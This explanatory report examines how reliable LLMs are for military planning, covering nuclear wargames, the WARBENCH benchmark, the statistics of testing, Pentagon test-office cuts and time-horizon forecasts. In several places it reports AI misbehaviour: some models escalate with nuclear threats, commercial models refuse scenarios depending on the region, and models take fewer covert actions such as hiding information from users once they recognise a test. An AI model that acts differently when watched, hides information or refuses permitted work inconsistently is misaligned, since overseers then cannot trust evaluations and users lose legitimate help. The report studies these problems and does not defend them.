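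GPT-5.2 did much better in games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and assessed that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking", because GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

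A tester who had watched only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 passive. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two. A dozen games per model are also too few to measure either effect precisely. Even so, the games give good reason to doubt that a model that is calm in one test will be calm in the next.

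These results are weaker evidence of how the models would treat a real nuclear crisis. Every game produced a winner, including those that ended in all-out nuclear war, so a player could destroy a continent and still win. Conceding territory moved a player closer to losing. The game's instructions also assigned personalities to the leaders and described one as unpredictable, so Gemini was partly playing its assigned role when it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool".

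Human players can behave strangely in wargames too. Drinkall cites a hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames make nuclear use more likely because they hide the human consequences. In 1983 senior American officials played a secret game called Proud Prophet, which the political scientist Paul Bracken says ended in a nuclear exchange that would have killed hundreds of millions of people. But Reid Pauly, who studied records of other Cold War games, found that elite American players were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne calls his models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, which is fair, but no officers played his game for comparison.

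### When information is missing or wrong

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested how well models plan when information is missing or contradictory. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to draw up a plan for each. They scored the plans on choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of the planner's own troops. They then deleted or contradicted part of each scenario and asked the models again. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best of the nine models.

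| Information supplied | Claude Opus 4.6's score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 20% removed | 0.82 |
| 40% removed | 0.74 |
| 60% removed | 0.52 |
| 40% replaced with conflicting reports | 0.48 |

Conflicting reports hurt performance much more than missing ones. At 40%, deletion lowered Claude's score by 0.10 points and contradiction lowered it by 0.36. An enemy who plants a few believable falsehoods may therefore gain more than one who hides the same number of facts.

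Part of the fall in scores was unavoidable. If a scenario names five priority targets in five sentences and the researchers delete three of those sentences, even an excellent general could name only two, but full marks require all five. Li and colleagues did not test officers on the same damaged scenarios, so nobody knows how far a good staff's score would have fallen.

The models' errors are more informative than their scores. When facts about terrain and civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, the models often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. They did not reliably become more cautious or ask for more information. A good intelligence officer would say that the reports disagree and suggest how to find out which is true. The models were asked to produce a plan, and they might do this more often if their instructions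 allowed it.

Three of the tested LLMs did the scoring, using checklists written by military law experts. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of them, so a third of its score came from its own grading. If it inflated its own scores, it probably did so in every row of the table, which would affect its lead over other models more than the drop from 0.84 to 0.48.

WARBENCH also tests tactics, because it reduces large wars to single engagements. A model might have to fight one battle of the Chinese Civil War but never decide how to win the whole war. Strategy usually involves vaguer information and longer delays, so a model that struggled with a single battle would probably struggle with strategy too.

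The commercial models sometimes refused to take part, and GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18% of the scenarios. All three commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, though the violence was similar. Refusals that depend on the region are much harder for a commander to plan around than a consistent refusal to discuss killing.

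### Bad strategy and unstable strategy

Suppose an officer asks a model 20 times how to respond to a blockade. If it recommends bombing the enemy's ports every time, its advice may be bad, but it is stable, and the officer can learn to discount it. If it recommends bombing ten times and negotiation ten times, its advice is unstable, and an officer who asked only once would not know that the model was just as likely to recommend the opposite.

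Shrivastava and colleagues measured this kind of instability in 2024. They gave five models the same military crisis repeatedly and let them answer in their own words. Each model's answers differed in meaning from one run to the next, and some recommended courses of action with almost nothing in common. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than the randomness that developers build into LLMs did.

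Those models are old, and nobody seems to have published the same test on current ones. Some variation is harmless. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents it could usefully summarise. When they repeated the conversation on another day, it added new kinds of document. They count this as a worrying inconsistency, but the second list did not contradict the first. Variation can also be useful, because a general who always made the same choice would be easy to beat.

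A better test of instability is whether a model's answer changes for a good reason. Rewording a question should not change whether a model chooses war, but adding a deadline should, because a player who will lose on the next turn has more reason to gamble than one who has time to recover. GPT-5.2's change in behavior in Payne's games may therefore have been a consistent strategy of taking enormous risks only when nothing else would work, rather than instability. The objection to that strategy would be that the risks were too great.

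Drinkall gave models the same scenario set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The setting made little difference to how often they attacked civilians, but Gemini struck dual-use targets, such as bridges and railway stations, 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. That difference could come from bias, or from Gemini taking into account that a sea has few such targets.

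Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal unstable advice and some fabricated facts, but not a bad strategy that the model recommends every time. Bad strategy is also harder to identify because experts disagree about what a country should do in a crisis. If Lindsay is right about judgment, they disagree partly about values, which no score can settle. They can still agree that a plan is wrong if it uses forces the army does not have or relies on a sensor that cannot see through the clouds, whatever the war is for. The evidence against LLMs is strongest on errors like these, which better tools and routine checks are also most likely to catch. The evidence that the models are too aggressive is much weaker, because that judgment depends on what was at stake and what a person would have done.

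Human strategists would also look inconsistent if researchers could test them in the same way. Asking a general about the same crisis 20 times wouldn't work, because he would remember his first answer. But researchers could give the same crisis to 20 staffs and to 20 runs of a model, vary the wording for both, and have experts judge the plans without knowing who wrote them. The judges would probably disagree about the best plan, but they could count the impossible ones. Researchers could also compare the spread of answers to see whether the model was less consistent than the officers.

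## Whether anyone can show that a military AI system is reliable

Showing that a military AI system almost never fails takes a large number of trials, and trials that resemble war are scarce. If a model faced the same crisis 20 times and never produced an impossible plan, that would be some evidence of reliability, but a model that produces one in every ten attempts would also get through 20 attempts without a mistake about 12% of the time. The Pentagon has also shrunk the office that oversees its weapons tests and given officials the power to waive some testing rules.

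### How many trials it takes

Suppose an army wants an air-defence system that fires on friendly aircraft less than once in 10,000 encounters. Testers fly five friendly aircraft past it, and it doesn't fire on any of them. A system that fired on friendly aircraft 45% of the time would pass this test about one time in twenty, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, this result can't rule out a failure rate of 45%.

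A system with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure. Statisticians call the value of *p* that makes this chance 5% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. For more than a few trials, this bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | about 10% |
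| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The army would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that its system meets the standard. If the system failed once, it would need about 47,000 in total. At ten flights a day, even 30,000 would take more than eight years. A simulator could run them much faster, but the reliability of the result would depend on how closely the simulator matched real flying conditions.

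The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand flights past the same radar on clear days would reveal little about how the system behaves in a storm. Testers must also notice every failure, which is easy when the failure is a missile launch and much harder when it is a subtle error in a campaign plan.

Many jobs need far fewer than 30,000 trials. If officers get a task wrong one time in ten, about 30 trials without an error are enough to show that a machine does better. So the claim that nobody can test military AI is too strong. The number of trials needed depends on how rare failures have to be, and it is highest for the decisions that worry skeptics most.

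Engineers can trust a bridge without testing thousands of copies because they know how steel behaves under load and can calculate whether the bridge will stand. No comparable theory predicts when an LLM will fail, so testers have to rely mostly on counting failures over many trials. Armies also trust generals without thousands of trials, but they promote them on thin evidence, and the promotions have sometimes been mistakes.

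### Why the right trials are hard to get

Wars are rare, as Lindsay argues, so testers have few past wars to build tests from. Even if a model made no serious mistake in any of WARBENCH's 136 scenarios, that would show only that its failure rate was probably below about 2%. Rewording each scenario a hundred times would not produce 13,600 independent trials, because a model that misunderstood one battle would probably misunderstand most of its rewordings.

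General-purpose models have no fixed list of uses. Testers can list the winds and loads an autopilot will meet as it keeps an aircraft level, but someone on GenAI.mil can ask for a leave request and then an assessment of a Chinese ship. A model that is excellent at writing leave requests could be poor at assessing ships.

One response is to approve a model only for particular jobs. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, proposes scoring a model's accuracy under the conditions of each mission instead of giving it blanket approval. He would have general models organise the work and narrower tools that testers have already checked carry it out. This makes testing manageable, but only for jobs that someone has thought of in advance. A strategic agent would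 be hard to approve this way because much of its job would be dealing with situations nobody had listed.

Developers also replace their models every few months. A new version may fix one fault and introduce another, so 30,000 trials of the old version without a failure are only indirect evidence about the new one.

Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised an emissions test and cut a diesel car's pollution while the test lasted, whereas LLMs can pick up similar behaviour in training. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In another study that year, OpenAI and the testing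 company Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from users, when they recognised a test.

Those models are no longer current, and a program that only labels tanks in photographs has no such awareness. The problem is more serious for agents. The LLMs in Payne's nuclear crises may well have recognised that they were in a game, as human players would have, so their threats are uncertain evidence of what they would do in a real crisis, as restraint would have been.

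Testers can partly get around this by hiding tests in ordinary work. Airports test their staff this way by inserting pictures of fake weapons into luggage scans. An army could slip manifests it has already checked into the pile an LLM reads each day. This works for cargo, but it would be hard to hide a simulated war in a headquarters' daily work.

### What the rules require

*Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* (2023) sets the main rules for weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets by themselves. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons. Developers must thoroughly check the hardware and software and then run realistic tests. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A summary from the Department of War adds that a weapon must have proved reliable under realistic conditions.

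The directive says the tests should provide "sufficient confidence", but it sets no acceptable failure rate, so an official could not tell from it whether a weapon needed 300 clean trials or 30,000. A single rate for all weapons would probably be a mistake, since some can do far more harm by accident than others. But without a rate for each weapon, the approving officials can decide for themselves what is "sufficient". They can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers.

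The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. It would therefore not cover the chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo, or an LLM that decided which front to reinforce, as long as people fired the weapons.

The National Academies' 2023 study of AI testing for the Air Force found that the service was still at an early stage in using modern AI. It recommended that the Air Force put a senior official in charge of AI testing and keep testing systems after fielding them. This advice suits systems that change often, but following it requires permanent staff.

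### Fewer people to oversee the tests

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam. The office oversees weapons tests, most of which the armed forces run themselves, and reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense, so that a service cannot simply approve its own purchases.

In the Department of Defense memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025), Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He gave officials seven days to issue the dismissal notices and end the office's support contracts. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, that this work slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

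Sources differ on the size of the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the earlier staff at 94, including 82 civilians. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, lists posts that add up to 89 civilians in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. A critical letter from members of the armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), puts the number of civilian posts before the cut at 126. The counts probably include different groups of people. By every count the office lost more than half its civilians, though by GAO's it later regained some posts.

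The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons, but the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. They thought the cuts had raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded faults. Overstretched staff have an interest in asking for more colleagues, but GAO agreed that the office's capacity had shrunk. It also noted that the changes had streamlined some processes.

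None of this proves that the Pentagon has fielded worse AI. GAO looked at weapons in general, and LLM assistants may never have been on the list. But the cuts leave fewer independent people to learn how to test AI. Outsiders can also see less of the office's work, because by the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website.

### The waiver board and the 30-day target

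The Department of War's January 2026 strategy memorandum lists testing among its "blockers" and sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. The board cannot cancel a test that Congress requires, but it might be able to waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which is the department's own policy. No such waiver seems to be public.

The memorandum also made its 30-day target for deploying new models a main criterion for buying AI. Completing 30,000 trials in that time would mean running 1,000 a day. A computer could easily do this if the trials were factual questions with known answers, but no army could run 1,000 realistic field exercises a day.

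The target may be more an ambition than a description of what happens. Officials have to certify that software is secure before it can run on a military network. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that this can take 12 to 18 months. It cites a mid-2026 survey in which no department decision-maker reported a wait of less than six months.

The department has a serious argument for haste. The memorandum points out that models improve so quickly that the military could end up using ones that are months or years old. A force that takes two years to test a model will always be using one its makers have abandoned, possibly with faults that later versions have fixed. The memorandum proposes instead to give systems to operators, gather their feedback within days and send out improvements. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers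 to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth goes further, saying the department now treats obstacles such as testing and contracting as "operational risks".

The old process was also flawed. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, GAO found in December 2025 that the rules for most weapons spending largely failed to bring in testers early, when faults are cheaper to fix. A department could reasonably want to replace such a process, but removing testers does not get them involved earlier.

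The memorandum's measures of success are also poorly suited to finding mistakes. It calls for figures on how fast officials deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Under the memorandum, future funding will depend largely on the usage and mission figures. Unless "mission impact" includes errors, a popular tool that is often wrong could score well. For example, the analyst who used a chatbot twice to produce the false report on the Chinese ship would have raised the usage figures.

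The war with Iran showed that AI could help American forces choose and strike targets very quickly. It did not show how often the AI was right, and Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody can give that figure. But Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in May that the war was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare, and that the question was no longer whether it worked but how to extend it to three million users.

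The Pentagon could probably find out how reliable Maven's target identifications were in Iran. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes there in 38 days, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Investigators could draw 300 of the AI's identifications at random and compare them with later photographs and intelligence. If they found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 1%. That would be good evidence about Maven's reliability in Iran, but much weaker evidence about a war with China, where the targets would be different and better hidden.

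### The office for responsible AI

A separate Pentagon office helps the department's components develop and use AI responsibly. In October 2026 GAO reported that this office had filled only three of its ten posts as of February and was unlikely to fill the rest while the Pentagon restructured its parent office. Its working council, meant to help different parts of the military share solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April.

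In GAO's survey of ten AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, as careful teams should. KJZZ reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so a survey of ten cannot show how common such mismatches are.

The department agreed to clarify the council's duties and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. GAO, which did not ask the department to slow down, argued that responsible practices make faster adoption possible, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The argument is plausible for a tool that officers would otherwise distrust, but less so for one they already like.

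### Testing every new model

Kane and Chaudhry accept much of the department's case. They call the removal of some barriers long overdue, and they want faster security approval, with provisional certificates and continuous monitoring. But they distinguish security approval from checking whether a system does its job. A model can be safe to install on a network and still mistake buses for missile launchers, so they would keep a separate performance test that nobody could relax.

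They want Congress to pay for independent testing centres at universities and federally funded laboratories, because the Pentagon relies heavily on companies' tests of their own products.

- They would compare a model with human analysts on classified data from real operations.
- They would attack it with hidden instructions and try to make it fabricate, and repeat these tests on every new version.
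- They would measure how carefully officers check its output at the speed of a real operation.

Repeating the tests would prevent an old result, good or bad, from following a model's successors for years.

Testers could build on earlier work with each new version by giving the old and new models the same 3,000 cases and looking first at those where the answers differ. If only 40 differed, experts could study them closely in a few days and learn whether the new model was better or worse. This comparison would miss any mistake that both versions make, so the centres would still need fresh cases. They would also have to keep the cases secret, or developers might train on them.

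The proposal's main weakness is that it suits narrow tasks better than strategy. A laboratory can establish whether a photograph shows a tank, but it can't establish whether accepting a ceasefire is the right decision, and no set of classified data is likely to contain enough similar decisions. Testing has limits even for machines with narrow tasks. Kane and Chaudhry note that American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three aircrew, despite decades of testing.

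Congress has already authorised a place to experiment with AI, a team to evaluate it and a committee to oversee it. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, but their claim about the deadlines is easy to check.

### How poor measurements mislead both sides

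People who think dependable AI is close often point to benchmark scores. One of the most quoted benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with automatic tests for each solution. OpenAI released it in 2024 after software developers had screened the problems for fairness. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

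The first fault makes a good model score lower than it should, while the second lets a model score higher by remembering answers instead of working them out. So when a company's score rose, readers could not tell how much of the rise came from better programming. If experts can make such mistakes in a field where a computer checks the answers, there is much more reason to doubt a score for strategic judgment.

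Skeptics often make the opposite mistake by treating an old result as a description of AI in general. Cummings does this with GPT-4. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Maven figures are two years old, but they attribute the HalluLens error rates to today's leading models, even though the benchmark tested models from 2024. *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement by HFES, a society of human-factors researchers, cites a 2024 study of ChatGPT and Bard, which Google renamed that same year, as part of its evidence that AI makes up facts. HFES sensibly asks for careful tests in the setting where people will use the AI, but old failures cannot predict what those tests would find.

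If nobody has properly measured how reliably a current model does a given military job, there is little basis for calling it either unreliable or nearly ready. Even a good score on a civilian test may fall far short of the reliability a weapon needs. For example, the stricter of the two usual time horizons uses an 80% success rate, which allows one failure in five.

Unreliability is easier to prove than reliability, however. If a current model produces ten impossible plans in 100 attempts, that is enough to show nobody should follow its plans unchecked. If it produces none, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Skeptics still have to run a test, but a fairly small one can prove their point about a particular model, whereas the department needs a much larger one to prove that the same model is safe to trust.

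## What present error rates imply about timelines

Even if a current model makes too many mistakes to run a war, that does not by itself show when AGI will arrive. How much we can infer about timelines from the mistakes depends partly on how surprising they would be if AGI were close.

### How much a failure should change a forecast

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. She then learns that the best current models still make serious mistakes. She would expect this with a probability of 95% if AGI were further off, and 80% if it were within five years, because inventions often keep failing until shortly before they work.

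To update her estimate, she multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence in that case. That gives 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 for "near" and 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 for "far". The probability of "near" is now 0.24 / 0.905, or about 27%, so the mistakes have lowered her estimate by less than four points.

She would learn more from how quickly the error rate is falling. Slow improvement would be rather surprising if AGI were five years away and unsurprising if it were thirty. Each row of this table starts again from 30%.

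| What she observes | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is far | New estimate that AGI is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious mistakes today | 0.80 | 0.95 | 27% |
| Slow improvement in reliability | 0.30 | 0.80 | 14% |
| Faster improvement | 0.70 | 0.20 | 60% |

The last row follows from the one above it, since improvement that isn't slow must be faster. So a skeptic who treats slow improvement as strong evidence for their view must also accept fast improvement as strong evidence against it.

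He could still object that the 0.80 is too high. If fabrication and brittleness are inherent in LLMs, and AGI needs a design without them, then systems close to AGI should already make far fewer mistakes. Lowering the 0.80 to 0.40 would bring the first estimate down to about 15%. But the history of Go counts against this objection, because amateurs could still exploit KataGo's weakness when it was already far better than any human.

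### Turning a success rate into time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, publishes the best-known measurements of time horizons. It gives a model more than a hundred software tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long each task takes a human expert. By May 2026, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

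Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple way to estimate how long a task a model can complete at a higher success rate. He assumed that an AI agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need for the task, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in each minute. An agent that succeeds at half of all 16-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of 32-hour tasks, because it would have to get through 16 hours twice.

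If *h* is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*). The longest task that the agent completes with success rate *p* is therefore

*h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this gives the following results.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes |

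Even 99% would be low for a strategic agent that had to make hundreds of decisions.

The model also gives a rough date. To grow from 14 minutes to 16 hours, the 99% horizon would have to double about 6.1 times. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, and its more recent estimates are close to four. Reaching 16 hours would therefore take about two years at four months per doubling, or three and a half at seven. Each further "nine", such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would add 13 months at the faster pace or almost two years at the slower one.

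These dates assume that horizons keep doubling at the same pace and that failure at any step ruins the whole task. They also apply only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly software jobs with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 99% reliability on these tasks might still be bad at choosing when to open peace talks.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR measured Mythos's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, well short of the 5.2 hours in the table. Measured 80% horizons usually fall short in this way. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts a factor of about three.

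One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that has an extra parameter, *k*, which is 1 if the risk is constant and below 1 if it falls. Every AI model Hamilton tested had a *k* below 1, and people had a lower one still, at about 0.37. This convinced Ord, whose *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) withdrew his assumption of a constant rate and put the typical *k* for AI agents at about 0.6.

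A risk of failure that falls as a task goes on makes short tasks less dependable. If an agent fails half of its 16-hour tasks, and most of those failures happen early, it must also fail many shorter tasks. Raising the ratio of logarithms in Ord's formula to the power 1/*k* accounts for this.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant risk | Longest task, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
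| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 1 second |

The measured figure of 3 hours 6 minutes falls between the values in the two columns. If the second column is right, reaching 16 hours at 99% would take about ten doublings instead of six, or 3.4 to 5.9 years.

But the second column should not be taken literally either. In METR's original data, people succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a *k* of 0.37, the same formula implies that a person can be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than about six hundredths of a second. People can do longer tasks than that and fail less than once in a hundred attempts, so a curve that fits the middle of the data can be far off at the extremes.

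METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, yet by Ord's account it gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long, a problem Hamilton warned about. Hamilton estimated that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell such curves apart if failures were as rare as one in 10,000. METR does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, is therefore right to say that there are no data at 95% or 99%. He adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all.

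The risk of failure may not fall during a task at all. Suppose half of the tasks are so hard that an agent always fails within minutes, and the rest are easy. The risk across all the tasks will seem to fall with time because the hard ones drop out early. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it is impossible to tell this apart from a real fall using METR's curve alone. Repeated runs of the same task can help, but Zhao's main analyses of them found no evidence that the risk falls for any model. They suggested that it rises for several leading models, although that result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

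If an agent's failures are concentrated in certain kinds of task, officers can learn which kinds to keep for themselves. Some concentration seems likely. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the risk of failure were constant, the horizon for succeeding four times in a row would be a quarter of the horizon for succeeding once. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that put it at a little under half, so an agent that succeeds once at a task is more likely than average to succeed at it again.

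### Whether reliability is improving more slowly

METR's 80% horizon grew twelvefold in a little over a year. According to Ord, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and five months later METR added Mythos to its chart at just over three hours. The 50% horizon grew about sixteenfold over the same period, from 59 minutes to at least 16 hours.

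METR changed its set of tasks over time, so these comparisons are rough. They still suggest that reliability follows capability with a delay rather than falling further behind. Mythos's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If both double every four months, a model should succeed 80% of the time at tasks that a model from about nine or ten months earlier completed 50% of the time. METR's original paper also found nearly the same doubling time for both, 204 and 207 days. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates but has not measured it.

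Almost all of the growth in these 80% figures came after December. The Decoder noted at the time that Opus 4.5 did no better at 80% than older models, so someone using the analyst's table would have chosen the row for slow improvement and concluded that AGI was probably far off. Five months later, the same person would have chosen the row for fast improvement. The measurements are also very noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that range spans 15 months of progress.

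The best evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy comes from a Princeton University study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, one that required browsing the web and handling files and another that simulated an airline's customer service. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made the tools fail on purpose and asked the models how confident they were. Accuracy rose a good deal over the period, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate improvement on the airline tasks and hardly any on the others.

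Some kinds of reliability did improve. The newest models stated their confidence more accurately and broke the airline's rules much less often, though the overall score excludes rule-breaking. But they still often failed tasks they could do on another attempt, and many were sensitive to the phrasing of instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

These results are weaker evidence about timelines than they seem, because of how the researchers define consistency. If an agent's success rate on a task is *p*, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails.

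| Success rate on every task | Consistency score | Chance of five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |

An agent whose success rate rose from 10% to 90% would end with the same consistency score it started with. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from capability, and their definition makes sense for someone who has to plan around an agent. A commander can plan around a radio that never reaches a certain valley more easily than one that reaches it only on some days. But someone forecasting AGI should care more about the last column, which could rise greatly while the consistency score stayed the same.

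Current agents are still inconsistent. In November 2026 a new test called ShellBench gave agents everyday errands involving emails, calendars and bills, and ran each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of attempts. Such failures are a good reason not to put current agents in charge of an army, but we can infer little about the trend from them, because nobody has published ShellBench results for the models of a year ago.

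### What happens in real research

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on how often its agents completed research tasks for its own staff. The futurist Ramez Naam used them to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he wrote that the agents succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He put their 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes and saw little change by July. In November, he used newer figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to estimate horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

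OpenAI's figure of fifteen minutes is far below METR's three hours for Mythos, partly because the two figures measure different people's time. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, much like a freelancer in the first week. Naam cites an estimate that an expert who already knows the project could be up to ten times faster. At that rate, Mythos's three hours would shrink to about 19 minutes, close to OpenAI's figure. Naam reports much larger gaps, of 33 and 41 times, but those compare the companies' figures with horizons he extrapolated for newer models, which METR had not measured.

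But ten is the top of the range, and a smaller factor would leave part of the gap unexplained. That part may be due to messy work, in which the goal is vague or the tools break. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. A staff officer's work is usually messy, so Naam's figures are probably a better guide to it than METR's.

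The lack of change up to July is less convincing, because the tasks may have become harder. Suppose that in January researchers gave an agent only their easy 15-minute jobs, and it completed 85% of them. By July it could complete 95% of the easy jobs, so they made half of its jobs hard ones, of which it completed 75%. Its overall rate would still be 85%. Something like this probably happened at OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that researchers assigned agents longer and more complex tasks over the year, and that success rates generally rose within several categories of difficulty.

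METR's newest results suggest that judgment is improving less than coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, included longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The time horizon on checkable tasks, however, had grown to about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months, according to a second-hand account, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

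### Work that tolerates mistakes

METR's results for GPT-5 show how much it helps to check an answer and try again. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. On a single attempt, it would therefore complete roughly half. A programmer who could test each answer and keep trying would eventually get about two-thirds of the tasks done, but someone who needed every attempt to succeed could rely on the model for only one-third.

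A failed attempt can often be retried in AI research, but not in a missile strike. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that very few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes, so a model's time horizon would presumably be shorter in war.

OpenAI's researchers evidently find their agents worth paying for despite the failures. OpenAI says that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices customers pay.

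Anthropic seems to have gained even more. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded in November that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several reasons for caution: the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, the measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before the report came out. Still, the company's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, so an AI that needed close supervision may already have sped up the development of its successors.

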